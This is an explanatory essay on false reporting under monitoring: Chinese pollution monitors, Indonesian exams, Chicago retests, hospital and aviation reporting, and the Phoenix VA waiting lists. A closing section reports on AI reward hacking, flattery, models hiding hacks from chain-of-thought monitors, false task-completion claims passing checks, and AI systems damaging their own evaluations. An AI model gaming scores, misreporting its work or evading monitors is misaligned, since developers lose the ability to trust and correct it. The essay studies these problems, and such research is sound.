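A principal gains little from stopping false reports if people can easily get the same result in another equally harmful way. In Ecuador, companies could offset almost every extra dollar of revenue with costs that the authority couldn't readily check. The company managers within £4 million of their target also replaced every pound of false profit with a pound of cuts. Stopping them from lying is worthwhile only if £1 of false profit does more harm than £1 of cuts. That might be true if the false profit would lead investors to put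 money into a failing company, but not if the cuts make a factory unsafe.

Controls on false reporting are more useful when managers don't find the alternative worthwhile. Managers who were more than £4 million short stopped manipulating once they couldn't falsify. Changing the reward can help too. Southern Water's steep penalty scale gave the company a strong incentive to avoid even a small shortfall by any available method. A more gradual scale would weaken that incentive, but it can also lead more people to distort results by smaller amounts. If all 100 managers in the example received £6,000 per £1 million instead of a bonus for reaching the target, each would cut £1 million, for a total of £100 million instead of £80 million.

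When false reporting gets harder, people sometimes do what the principal wanted. In Gujarat, more truthful audits led plants to reduce their pollution, and in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, a loan applicant who could no longer profit from faking earned a credential. Before tightening checks, a principal therefore needs to know how else people can change the measured result. At the sewage works, rescheduling missed samples removed the reward for stopping the flow, so reducing pollution became a more attractive way to pass.

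## What happened to the data when real organisations tightened their checks?

To find out whether decision-makers learn more when false reporting gets harder, researchers need a second source of data that the people being checked can't influence, such as satellite measurements or a retest. Such sources exist for air pollution in China and school tests in Chicago, but the evidence on company accounts is harder to interpret.

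### Automatic pollution monitors in China

Chinese city officials improve their chances of promotion by meeting the central government's targets, which in recent years have included air pollution. Cities used to collect their own readings and send them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Officials could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

The government then automated the network in three waves, with deadlines in January 2013, January 2014 and November 2014. Stations now send their readings to the central government in real time, and the system raises an alert if readings from nearby stations are inconsistent.

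Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. They focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres wide, because the stations kept the same equipment for measuring it. Reported PM10 immediately jumped by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average level after the switch. Neither satellite measurements of haze nor the air monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities showed a jump. The air hadn't suddenly become dirtier, so the old reports must have been too low.

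Some cities switched before their deadline and might have chosen a date just before a seasonal fall in pollution, which would have hidden part of the increase. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the increase was 57 micrograms.

False reporting also seems to have stayed lower. Reported PM10 was still about a quarter higher 7 to 12 months after the switch to automated monitoring, although that estimate is imprecise. Ghanem and Zhang had earlier found that readings from 2001 to 2010 clustered suspiciously around the limit for a "blue-sky day". Greenstone and colleagues found no such clustering at any official threshold after automation. Officials could still tamper with the air around a monitor, for instance by spraying water near it, as Chinese media have reported.

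The new readings also matched the satellite data better, but only in some comparisons. In this table, 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relationship:

| Correlation between reported PM10 and satellite data | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 0.087 | 0.138 |
| Adjusted for weather and month | 0.225 | 0.389 |
| Also adjusted for lasting differences between stations | 0.120 | 0.121 |

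The last row shows how closely changes at each station follow changes in the satellite data above it. Automation made no difference to this, so the improvement is mainly in comparisons between places. Greenstone and colleagues point out that the satellite measure varies little over time in any one place, so this test might miss a real improvement. The satellites also measure particles throughout the height of the atmosphere, so even perfect ground-level readings wouldn't match them exactly.

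The old data were especially misleading for comparing cities, which a government has to do when deciding where to act. Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities. It was statistically significant in 33 of them and exceeded 75 micrograms in 12, while other cities showed little sign of under-reporting, so the government couldn't have corrected the old figures by adding the same amount to each city.

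Cities with dirtier air were more likely to under-report, so the old figures understated the gap between clean and dirty cities. This finding depends on an estimate of true pollution before the switch, which the researchers made with a neural network trained on later ground readings, satellite data and weather.

The main weakness of the study is that other things changed at the same time. A daily average now required at least 20 hours of data, up from 12, which made it harder to leave out hours with high pollution. That rule alone can't explain the results, because reported PM10 also jumped at stations that had few missing readings beforehand.

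The government also began to publish hourly readings. Online searches for anti-haze masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. These increases suggest that residents wanted more protection, but the study can't separate the effect of the higher readings from that of the publicity. Official figures got worse as monitoring improved, as they did in Gujarat, where reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell.

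### Computer-based exams in Indonesia

Indonesian pupils used to take a national exam at the end of junior secondary school, and the results strongly affected which senior secondary school they could attend. Cheating was common. Pupils copied from each other or obtained the answers in advance, and teachers reportedly corrected pupils' answers before sending the answer sheets off.

In 2015 the education ministry began giving each school an integrity score from 0 to 100, based largely on suspicious patterns in its pupils' answers. A third of schools scored below 70, which the ministry treats as sufficient evidence of cheating. The ministry shared the scores with district governments but punished nobody, and between 2015 and 2016 the scores of 74% of schools changed by less than 10 points.

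The ministry also started to move the exam from paper to computers. Each pupil received a different selection of questions from a bank of 30,000 per subject, so copying and leaked answer sheets were of little use. The computer marked the answers and sent them to the ministry encrypted, so teachers could not change them.

Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues (2024), in *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, studied 39,420 schools. They compared score changes at schools that switched from paper exams between 2017 and 2019 with score changes at schools that still used paper in 2019. Switching lowered the average score by 6.3 points out of 100 in the first year, about half a standard deviation.

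Pupils might also have scored lower because they weren't used to computers. To test this, Berkhout and colleagues compared schools with and without a computer lab, and schools with integrity scores above and below 70. Their estimates imply that test scores at these schools fell by 6.6 points on average. The fall would have been 5.8 points if every school had responded like those with a lab, and 3.4 points if schools with integrity scores below 70 had responded like those above.

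Cheating at the suspicious schools therefore explains about four times as much of the fall as a lack of computers does. But about half of the fall would have remained without that cheating, perhaps because the integrity scores missed some cheating or because the new format was harder for everyone.

The evidence that cheating fell is indirect, because the ministry can't calculate an integrity score for a computer-based exam and enters 100 instead. There is better evidence from schools that were still using paper. Their integrity scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of schools in the district that switched to computers. Teachers from other schools supervise the exams, and Berkhout and colleagues suggest that those who could no longer cheat at their own schools may have become stricter when supervising elsewhere.

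Whether the old scores were useful depended on what people used them for. The next table covers 226 districts in which every school had switched by 2019. It shows how closely the rankings in other years matched those of 2015, when all of these schools used paper:

| Ranking | 2014 | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools within their district | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Districts | 0.65 | 0.67 | −0.10 |

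Schools within a district kept roughly the same order after the switch, but the ranking of districts in 2019 was almost unrelated to the ranking in 2015. Cheating was concentrated in particular regions, and if neighbouring schools inflate their scores by similar amounts, the differences between them change little. The old scores could still help a parent compare local schools, but they could badly mislead a ministry comparing districts.

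To test whether the new ranking was better, Berkhout and colleagues checked the scores against ten characteristics that earlier research had linked to learning. For eight of them, the computer-based scores fitted the expected pattern better than the paper scores did. For example, a district with a literacy rate 10 percentage points higher scored about 1.2 points lower on average in the paper exams, but 1.6 points higher in the computer exams.

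The gap in exam scores between the richest and poorest fifths of districts, ranked by spending per person, grew from 0.5 points to 6.2. The paper exams had hidden a problem that the government would want to consider when allocating money to schools. Some of the increase could reflect less experience with computers in poor districts, since schools without a computer lab lost more points.

As far as the scores show, the switch didn't improve learning within three years. The government stopped holding the national exams in 2020, so nobody can study longer-term effects. Using computers cut the yearly cost of running the exams from about $9.2 million to $2.4 million, not counting the initial investment in equipment.

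Berkhout and colleagues also cite studies of cameras in Romania, outside monitors in Italy, central marking in New York and tablet-based tests in India, all of which found that cheating and test scores fell. But lower scores alone don't show that the results became more informative, because cheating that helps every pupil equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

A government could also reduce the reward for cheating. The RISE Programme recommends using different tests for different purposes, because a test is more likely to give accurate results when less depends on it. This leaves the government with at least one measure that people have little reason to falsify.

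### Retesting suspicious classes in Chicago

While China and Indonesia made false results harder to produce, Chicago's public schools tried to detect them afterwards. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt developed a method that combines unexpected changes in test scores with suspicious answer patterns. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary school classes each year.

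The school district already retested about 100 classes a year. It had recently concentrated on those with the largest gains, so excellent teachers came under suspicion along with cheats. Punishment was extremely rare. In 2002 the district invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose which classes to retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results.

The district retested 117 classes three to four weeks after the original exam. Specially trained staff gave the new test and guarded the answer sheets. Seventy-six of the classes were under suspicion, including four reported in anonymous tips. The other 41 were for comparison. Some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and the rest were chosen at random.

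A typical pupil gains about 15 points in a year. The reading results were:

| Type of class | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest | Gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 | 7.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | +0.5 | 21.1 |
| Random selection (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 | 12.2 |

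Staff told pupils that the retest wouldn't affect them, so some may have tried less hard. Scores in the comparison classes barely fell, which suggests that this mattered little. The comparison classes also help to rule out luck. A class with an unusually large gain often does worse the next time even if nobody cheated, but the classes with large gains and normal answers kept their gains.

The benefit of checking answers as well as gains was clearest in maths. The classes with suspicious answers had gained 30.0 points, and those with large gains but normal answers had gained 28.8. Anyone who looked only at the gains would have thought both groups of teachers equally good. On the retest, the classes with suspicious answers lost 10.7 points, while those with normal answers lost 3.3.

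The best predictor of a large fall in scores on the retests was a pattern of pupils in a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Identical blocks of answers were a much weaker predictor, even though they look more incriminating.

Detection therefore gave the district better information about the classes it checked, but the district could check only some classes. Its budget allowed at most 120 retests, while Jacob and Levitt estimated that about 200 classes cheated each year. Some principals and parents also refused to allow a retest.

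The district investigated 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a year's worth of learning. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, later reported that six teachers lost their jobs and three principals were reprimanded. These penalties might have deterred others, especially since *Rotten Apples* found that cheating responds strongly to small changes in incentives. But the retests followed a single exam, so they can't show whether cheating fell the following year.

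### Does stricter enforcement make company accounts more informative?

Company accounts depend partly on managers' judgement, which makes it harder to separate false information from useful information. Suppose a manager learns that a large customer may soon go bankrupt. He can reduce this year's reported profit to allow for the loss, and investors will learn about the problem early. The same freedom lets him hide a loss he knows is coming. Strict enforcement may discourage managers from hiding losses, but also from reporting them early.

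Germany tightened its checks on listed companies' accounts in 2005. A new panel began to review companies, mostly chosen at random, and the financial regulator could order a company to publish any errors. In 2007 the panel examined 135 companies, and the regulator disclosed errors at 35.

Managers then used less discretion in their accruals. *Enforcement, Managerial Discretion, and the Informativeness of Accruals* also examined whether those accruals became a better guide to companies' prospects. Using data from 2002 to 2007, it compared 310 German companies with 132 in Austria and Switzerland, where enforcement hardly changed. It looked at the part of accruals that a company's sales and fixed assets don't explain, where managers have the most freedom.

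These accruals became less informative in Germany relative to Austria and Switzerland. They became less closely related to share returns and worse at predicting the next year's cash flow and profit. The next-year profit that investors could expect from each extra €1 of these accruals fell by 31 cents relative to the change in the other two countries.

Much of that difference came from outside Germany. The figure fell by about 13 cents in Germany and rose by about 18 cents in the comparison countries. Neither change is statistically strong by itself, but the difference between them is. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that, without the new system, German accounts would have improved as those in the comparison countries did. Many companies also adopted international accounting standards in 2005, but the result holds among companies that had adopted them earlier.

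Other research on the same reform suggests the opposite. The paper cites a 2012 study by Ernstberger and co-authors, which found that German shares became easier to trade and that companies' valuations rose. A 2012 study by Hitz and co-authors found that the regulator's error announcements told investors something new. Ernstberger and co-authors also interpreted the fall in unusual accruals as a sign of better accounts, but accruals would become less unusual whether managers stopped hiding losses or stopped sharing what they knew.

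These findings can all be true, because investors may trade more willingly when they are less afraid of fraud, even if they learn less from managers' estimates. Enforcement can also cost companies more than they gain from it. A 2019 study of UK companies by Christensen and co-authors found that stricter enforcement made shares easier to trade but lowered companies' value overall. Enforcement fairly clearly reduces managers' use of discretion, but it is less clear whether this makes accounts more informative.

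### Would looser checks have produced better data?

In Alonso and Câmara's model, less auditing can improve information because it leads the agent to choose a better test. The people in the pollution and school studies had little choice of test. Chinese stations measured PM10 with the same equipment before and after automation. Indonesia's ministry drew its paper and computer exams from the same bank of questions, and Chicago's pupils all took the same standardised test.

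In the model, too, stricter checks improve information when the test is fixed. The results from China, Indonesia and Chicago are therefore good evidence for tightening checks on a number that the principal defines. They don't test the argument for looser checks when agents design their own evidence, so they don't contradict it.

Chinese officials did have one choice about the evidence, since they could leave out some hours of data. When the government automated the readings, it restricted that choice by raising the minimum number of hours. This fits the model too, in which a perfect audit can work well if the principal also sets a high enough standard for the test.

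Of these cases, the German one comes closest to Alonso and Câmara's warning, because managers had more freedom to decide what investors would learn and there is evidence that they revealed less. But their reason was probably different from the one in the model. Managers may have avoided judgements they would have to defend to the authorities, whereas the model's designer weakens the test because a strict audit makes people believe the test's results.

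A company could test the theory directly on managers who design their own product trials. It could randomly assign them to lighter or heavier audits, then record which customers they chose for each trial and how well the adopted products sold. In Alonso and Câmara's example, about 93% of the products the executive adopts are good under the best imperfect audit, compared with 75% under a perfect one. The company would have to wait for the sales figures to see this difference.

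## Does fear of being caught keep bad news from reaching the top?

An agent can sometimes hide a bad result without falsifying a number, by leaving the problem out of his report or waiting for somebody else to mention it. In a large organisation, bad news usually passes through several people before it reaches anyone who can act on it, and each of them may have a reason to soften it.

### How reports change on the way up

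Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors. He thought that under many common conditions these distortions build up from level to level instead of cancelling out, so people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He expanded the theory in a book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

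Suppose 100 of a company's projects are in trouble, and each of four levels of management leaves out one in ten of the troubled projects it hears about. The number that reaches the chief executive is:

100 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = about 66

Suppose 100 projects are in trouble, and the news passes through four levels of managers, each of which leaves out a tenth of the troubled projects it hears about. The executive at the top hears about only 66, although no manager has hidden much. If each level left out a fifth, she would hear about 41. She could correct the total if she knew how much each level leaves out, but she still wouldn't know which projects were missing. If she knows only that the share is between nothing and a fifth, a report of 66 troubled projects could mean that there are anywhere from 66 to about 160.

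Downs's remedy was to have more than one channel of information, including some that bypass the middle levels. This lets people at the top check how much the official channel distorts information, though the extra channels look wasteful.

Officials can also hide bad news by reporting figures that barely change. *Performance management in the Russian public sector* (Kalgin, 2013) studied about 300 performance indicators that 83 Russian regions reported from 2007 to 2011. The federal government used them to allocate grants and judge governors, and governors used them to judge their own staff. Kalgin expected ambitious officials to inflate unaudited figures and cautious ones to report almost no change, since a rise or fall of 1% attracts no questions. He found signs of both, but the cautious pattern was more common. Flat figures may also be accurate, so the pattern alone can't show how many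 officials were hiding something.

### Fear of the lie and fear of the result

Suppose a manager discovers that his project has failed. If he admits it, he incurs a penalty B, such as a lost bonus. If he hides it, an audit exposes him with probability p, and he then pays B plus a further penalty F for the lie. Admitting the failure is cheaper if:

B < p × (B + F)

This is the earlier condition for deterring false reports, with B as the gain from lying. With an audit probability of 20%, it gives these results:

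| Penalty for the failure | Extra penalty for hiding it | Cost of admitting it | Expected cost of hiding it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £40,000 | £0 | £8,000 | Admit |
| £5,000 | £40,000 | £5,000 | £9,000 | Admit |
| £20,000 | £40,000 | £20,000 | £12,000 | Hide |
| £20,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 | £24,000 | Admit |

A manager is more likely to admit a failure if he fears punishment for lying, and less likely to if he fears punishment for the failure itself. An audit that exposes both the lie and the failure can therefore have either effect. If a company that used to punish neither introduces audits at this rate, its managers will keep admitting failures under the penalties in the second row but start hiding them under those in the third.

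Admitting a failure may also attract auditors. If the manager in the second row expects them to come and find other faults that will cost him £10,000, admitting the failure will cost him £15,000 in total, so he will hide it.

The company could encourage candour by setting B to zero, but managers would then have less reason to prevent failures in the first place.

### Why a well-run hospital unit may report more errors

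In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected to find fewer drug errors in hospital units with better leadership. She studied eight units in two American teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Staff also answered a survey about their managers and colleagues.

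Units detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, and the rate was higher where staff rated their nurse managers more highly. The correlation between the detected error rate and the manager's coaching was 0.74. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey results, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and this ranking closely matched the detected error rates except in one unit.

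Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Her data offer some support for this. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31 with errors that also appeared in the charts, and the weaker correlation could be due to chance. But with eight units and no independent count of all errors, she couldn't separate how many errors staff made from how many they reported.

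Counts of reported errors can rank units in the wrong order. If one unit makes 20 errors and reports 80% of them, its count is 16. If another makes 30 and reports 30%, its count is 9. A hospital that rewarded low counts would reward the unit that made more errors and encourage both to report less.

A high count isn't a reliable sign of a good unit either. *Nurses' safety attitudes and their impact on patient outcomes in acute‐care hospitals* (2021) reviewed six studies of medication errors. Four linked better safety attitudes to fewer errors, all using what nurses reported or recorded. Nurses who are afraid to speak up should report fewer errors, so these results suggest that good attitudes may prevent some errors as well as bring others to light. The review *Psychological safety and patient safety* (2025) found a significant link between staff feeling safe to speak up and patients' safety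 in only five of nine studies, and all five findings needed qualification.

A hospital can learn more by comparing voluntary reports with errors found in another way, such as chart reviews. If a unit reports few of the errors found in its charts, its low count probably reflects underreporting.

### Immunity for pilots who report their mistakes

Aviation regulators have tried to separate the two fears by protecting people who report honest mistakes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. The FAA soon asked NASA, the US space agency, to take over, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA since 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares the reports.

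A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection excludes deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence. Pilots also can't use it if the FAA has found them in violation within the past five years.

People clearly use NASA's reporting system, which has received more than two million reports, but the number of accidents it has prevented is harder to show. Flying in the United States has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

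Denmark offers a clearer test of whether protection increases reporting. A 2001 law made it compulsory for aviation staff to report incidents, kept their reports confidential and protected them from punishment for what they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 report by the Global Aviation Information Network, describes a rise in reports from Danish air traffic controllers from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Incidents can't have become 60 times as common in that time, so most must previously have gone unreported. But the law introduced protection and compulsion together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

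### Why acting on every complaint can silence informants

Immunity protects people who report their own mistakes, but someone who reports her boss also risks retaliation from him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) modelled this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* and found that a principal who responds too readily to complaints may stop receiving them.

Suppose an employee knows that her boss is committing fraud. Reporting him would be worth £3,000 to her, because she would feel guilty if she said nothing. He threatens to do her £10,000 of harm, perhaps by blocking her promotion, if headquarters ever investigates him. Compare two policies:

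| Policy | Chance of an investigation after a complaint | Chance without a complaint | Extra harm she expects from complaining | Does she complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | 100% | 0% | £10,000 | No |
| Muted response | 50% | 25% | £2,500 | Yes |

Under the first policy, an investigation proves that she complained. Her boss also loses nothing by threatening her, because he never has to carry out the threat if she stays silent. Under the second policy, an investigation might have started at random. He would have to threaten her with more than £12,000 of harm to silence her, and he would then have to carry out the threat a quarter of the time even though she had said nothing.

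The muted policy has drawbacks. Headquarters ignores half of the complaints it receives and spends time investigating offices where nobody has complained. It also has to keep to the policy when a convincing complaint arrives, which will be hard if the alleged offence is serious. The policy works in this example only because the complainant values speaking up for its own sake. If she cared only about stopping the fraud, a weaker response would reduce the benefit of complaining as much as it reduced the risk.

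Severe punishment of offenders can also make complaints less reliable. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a boss who may abuse several employees. If the punishment is large compared with what he gains, he becomes less inclined to abuse one employee when he has already abused another. A victim then has less reason to expect that her colleagues were also abused and will support her. Employees, abused or not, also become more willing to report when they expect others to do so. As a result, reports can become almost uninformative, and abuse remains likely. One of the remedies the paper proposes is a lighter punishment.

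### The waiting lists at the Phoenix veterans' hospital

The VA aimed to see patients within 14 days and included this goal in employees' performance contracts. In 2013, the director of its Phoenix hospital system made faster access to primary care a "Wildly Important Goal", and posters showed each clinic's progress.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) describes how staff met such goals. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they based the patient's "desired date" on the next free appointment or the doctor's availability, as at the southern Arizona clinic. Eleven staff said they had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days by entering a later desired date, or that someone had told them to. At another VA site, schedulers changed the dates automatically to keep their names off a list of people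 who missed the goal.

Phoenix staff also kept some patients out of the figures. They printed appointment requests and left them in their desks for days or weeks, and the official wait did not start during that time. The inspectors found more than 3,500 waiting patients who were not on the official list. For August 2013, the director claimed that 50% of new patients had received a primary care appointment within 14 days, but the inspectors estimated 16%. Some schedulers admitted changing dates because of pressure to meet the goals, although the later criminal investigation made no finding of intentional manipulation.

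The inspectors identified 28 patients with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

Many people had already raised the alarm:

| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 2005 | The Inspector General published 18 reports on scheduling and delays | The VA disputed some findings and promised improvements, but problems continued |
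| April 2010 | A headquarters memo listed "gaming strategies" and explained how to detect them | In May 2013, headquarters excused hospital directors from certifying that they followed the scheduling rules that year |
| January 2012 | The regional office found that Phoenix was recording desired dates incorrectly | A second regional review found continuing problems in May 2013 |
| July 2013 | A Phoenix analyst called the claimed success unethical, and an ethics review recommended publishing the number of patients waiting | The hospital didn't publish the number at that time |

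In 2012, the Inspector General had also calculated that 49% of first-time mental health patients nationally received a full evaluation within 14 days, while the VA had reported 95%.

The bad news therefore reached senior officials several times. Fear of missing the target helps explain the false dates, but it doesn't explain why headquarters failed to act on the warnings. The VA Office of Inspector General blamed the VA's health service for not holding senior leaders responsible for fixing the problem. Headquarters also weakened the penalty for false figures when it waived the certification, while managers still had reason to fear long waits.

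Fear may have kept some staff quiet. Twenty-six current and former employees complained of problems such as bullying, reprisals and fear of losing their jobs, but the inspectors couldn't substantiate their allegations, which were mostly anecdotal. Major changes came only after complainants, including a retired Phoenix doctor, went outside the chain of command. After the national media covered the story, the inspectors received roughly 225 allegations about Phoenix and 445 about manipulated waiting times elsewhere.

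The VA then removed the 14-day goal from performance contracts, which reduced the penalty for admitting a long wait. It also made false entries easier to trace. Some of the controls that record changes had been off in Phoenix's scheduling software, and the VA Office of Inspector General had the VA switch them on at every hospital. *VA Outlines Actions Taken to Improve Access to Care* (Department of Veterans Affairs, 2014) includes the secretary's apology to veterans. The VA accepted all 24 of the inspectors' recommendations, which included routinely checking scheduling accuracy at Phoenix and using patient and staff satisfaction to judge its managers.

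Removing the goal from contracts was unlikely to be enough by itself, because staff at the southern Arizona clinic had entered false dates even when physicians' pay didn't depend on waiting times.

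## Do the same effects appear when AI systems are trained and tested on proxy measures?

AI developers also rely on measures that can diverge from their goals. They can't directly measure whether a language model, the kind of AI that produces text and computer code, is helpful or honest. Instead, they use proxy measures, such as the number of automatic checks the model's code passes or a rating from software that predicts what people would prefer. In training, the model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

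Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving the goal. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of raters who struggle to tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing mistake. A model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter its users, and if longer answers get better ratings, it can also learn to pad its answers.

The earlier terms apply to two different agents, the model and the company that develops it:

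| | Model in training | Developer publishing test results |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The developer | Customers, investors and governments |
| Report | The model's score | The published scores |
| Detection | Monitors, and held-out tests that played no part in training | Outside evaluators |
| Prevention | Test environments that the model can't alter | Rules on which version and which results count |

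A developer can therefore be deceived by its own model's score, and can also mislead others with scores that are individually correct.

### A penalty that changed the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use a second model, called a monitor, to check this reasoning for signs of reward hacking. OpenAI found that monitors are far worse at detecting it if they see only a model's actions and answers. The written reasoning is therefore valuable evidence, provided training doesn't distort it.

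Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
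| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted the words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, although it had probably risen. If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number rose in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there would have been 126 at the end. Eleven hacks at the start and 46 at the end would not have been mentioned in the reasoning, so a monitor that relied on those mentions would have missed about four times as many at the end as at the start.

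This was a small run, and Google didn't use it to produce any model it released. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, since a model may pick up more shortcuts during training even without the penalty.

OpenAI had studied the same kind of pressure in 2025 and found that training a model's reasoning to meet set criteria could improve performance in the short run, but did not end all misbehaviour and could lead the model to hide its intent. OpenAI advised developers against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. Google cites its own result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

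The effect resembles that of punishing managers who admit that a project has failed.

Leaving the reasoning out of the scoring helps but may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that training on answers alone can also make reasoning less revealing, in two ways. A model trained to give answers that look safe may start to write reasoning that looks safe as well. The reasoning also comes before the answer and influences it, so if harmless-looking reasoning tends to precede high-scoring answers, training will reinforce both. Neither process requires the model to plan a deception. The paper proposes a remedy for each. More broadly, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

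### Reward hacking as an incomplete contract

An incomplete contract leaves out some of what the principal wants. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers who are paid for measured tasks neglect tasks that nobody measures. Wang and Huang apply this to AI training, where the scoring system takes the place of the contract.

In their model, an AI system divides a limited amount of effort between several qualities of its work. Let w be the true value of a quality, r the weight it has in the score, and d the degree to which the score drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if each quality had this weight:

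measured quality: d × r + (1 − d) × w

unmeasured quality: (1 − d) × w

Take two equally valuable qualities, of which the score covers only one. Let w and r both equal 1, and suppose that each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division of effort is half and half, but the system divides it as follows:

| Influence of the score (d) | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value, as a share of the best possible |
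|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 4% | 83% |

Wang and Huang proved that some loss of this kind is inevitable whenever the score influences behaviour and leaves something out. The loss can be small, however. In the table, it is under 1% when the influence is 0.2. Their result is about neglected qualities, so it doesn't imply that every AI system will falsify results.

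They argue that the problem grows when AI systems use tools such as web browsers and databases, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs its own check. If every pair needs one, a system with 5 tools has 15 things to check (5 tools and 10 pairs), and a system with 20 tools has 210 (20 tools and 190 pairs). A developer who can run only two checks per tool would cover two-thirds of them with 5 tools but 19% with 20. In practice, coverage may fall more slowly, because one test of the finished work may reveal faults in many interactions.

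Wang and Huang also suggest that a sufficiently capable system may stop exploiting gaps in its evaluation and start damaging the evaluation itself. They call this a move from Goodhart's problem to Campbell's. Unlike their result about neglected qualities, this is a conjecture with only a partial formal argument behind it.

### How much do several checks help?

If no single check is reliable, a developer can use several. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, studied AI assistants that report whether they have completed a task. If the checks work independently, the chance that a false claim escapes all of them is the product of the chances that it escapes each one. For three checks that each catch half of false claims, this is:

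0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

False claims that nobody catches can therefore make up at most 12.5% of all claims. This limit doesn't apply to the claims that pass, which are the ones the developer will rely on. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 800 are false, and the checks never reject a true one. The result depends heavily on whether the checks make the same mistakes:

| | Three independent checks | Three checks that miss the same claims |
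|---|---|---|
| False claims that pass | 100 | 400 |
| True claims that pass | 200 | 200 |
| Share of passed claims that are false | 33% | 67% |

In the second column, the two extra checks add nothing. Three monitors built on the same language model might likewise do little better than one, because they could all miss the same things.

Su treats the strength of each check as fixed and leaves the agent's response to later work. This matters if the developer also uses the checks to score the model in training. False claims that all three checks miss will earn full marks, so training will favour them, and the checks may stop being independent even if they were at the start. Keeping one check out of training avoids this, at least until the developer starts using that check to choose between models.

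### When more optimisation makes the result worse

A proxy that works well for ordinary answers can be a poor guide among the highest-scoring ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of heavily optimising a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Higher scores still indicate better results if large errors are rare enough, but if they are too common, the highest scores mostly reflect error and further optimisation is useless or, in some cases, harmful.

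For example, suppose a developer generates several answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and the scoring software makes ordinary errors of the same size. In the second and third cases below, one answer in 1,000 also triggers a fault that gives it an enormous score. The table shows the average true quality of the answer that the developer keeps:

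| Answers generated | Ordinary errors only | With the fault, affected answers are average | With the fault, affected answers are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9 | 60.8 | 60.3 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 66.0 | 61.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 26.8 |
| 10,000 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Ordinary errors are large here, but if they are the only errors, generating more answers always helps. The fault has almost no visible effect in a set of 10 answers but determines the outcome in a set of 10,000. With 10,000 answers, the developer would do as well by picking one at random if the affected answers are average, and much better if they are worthless.

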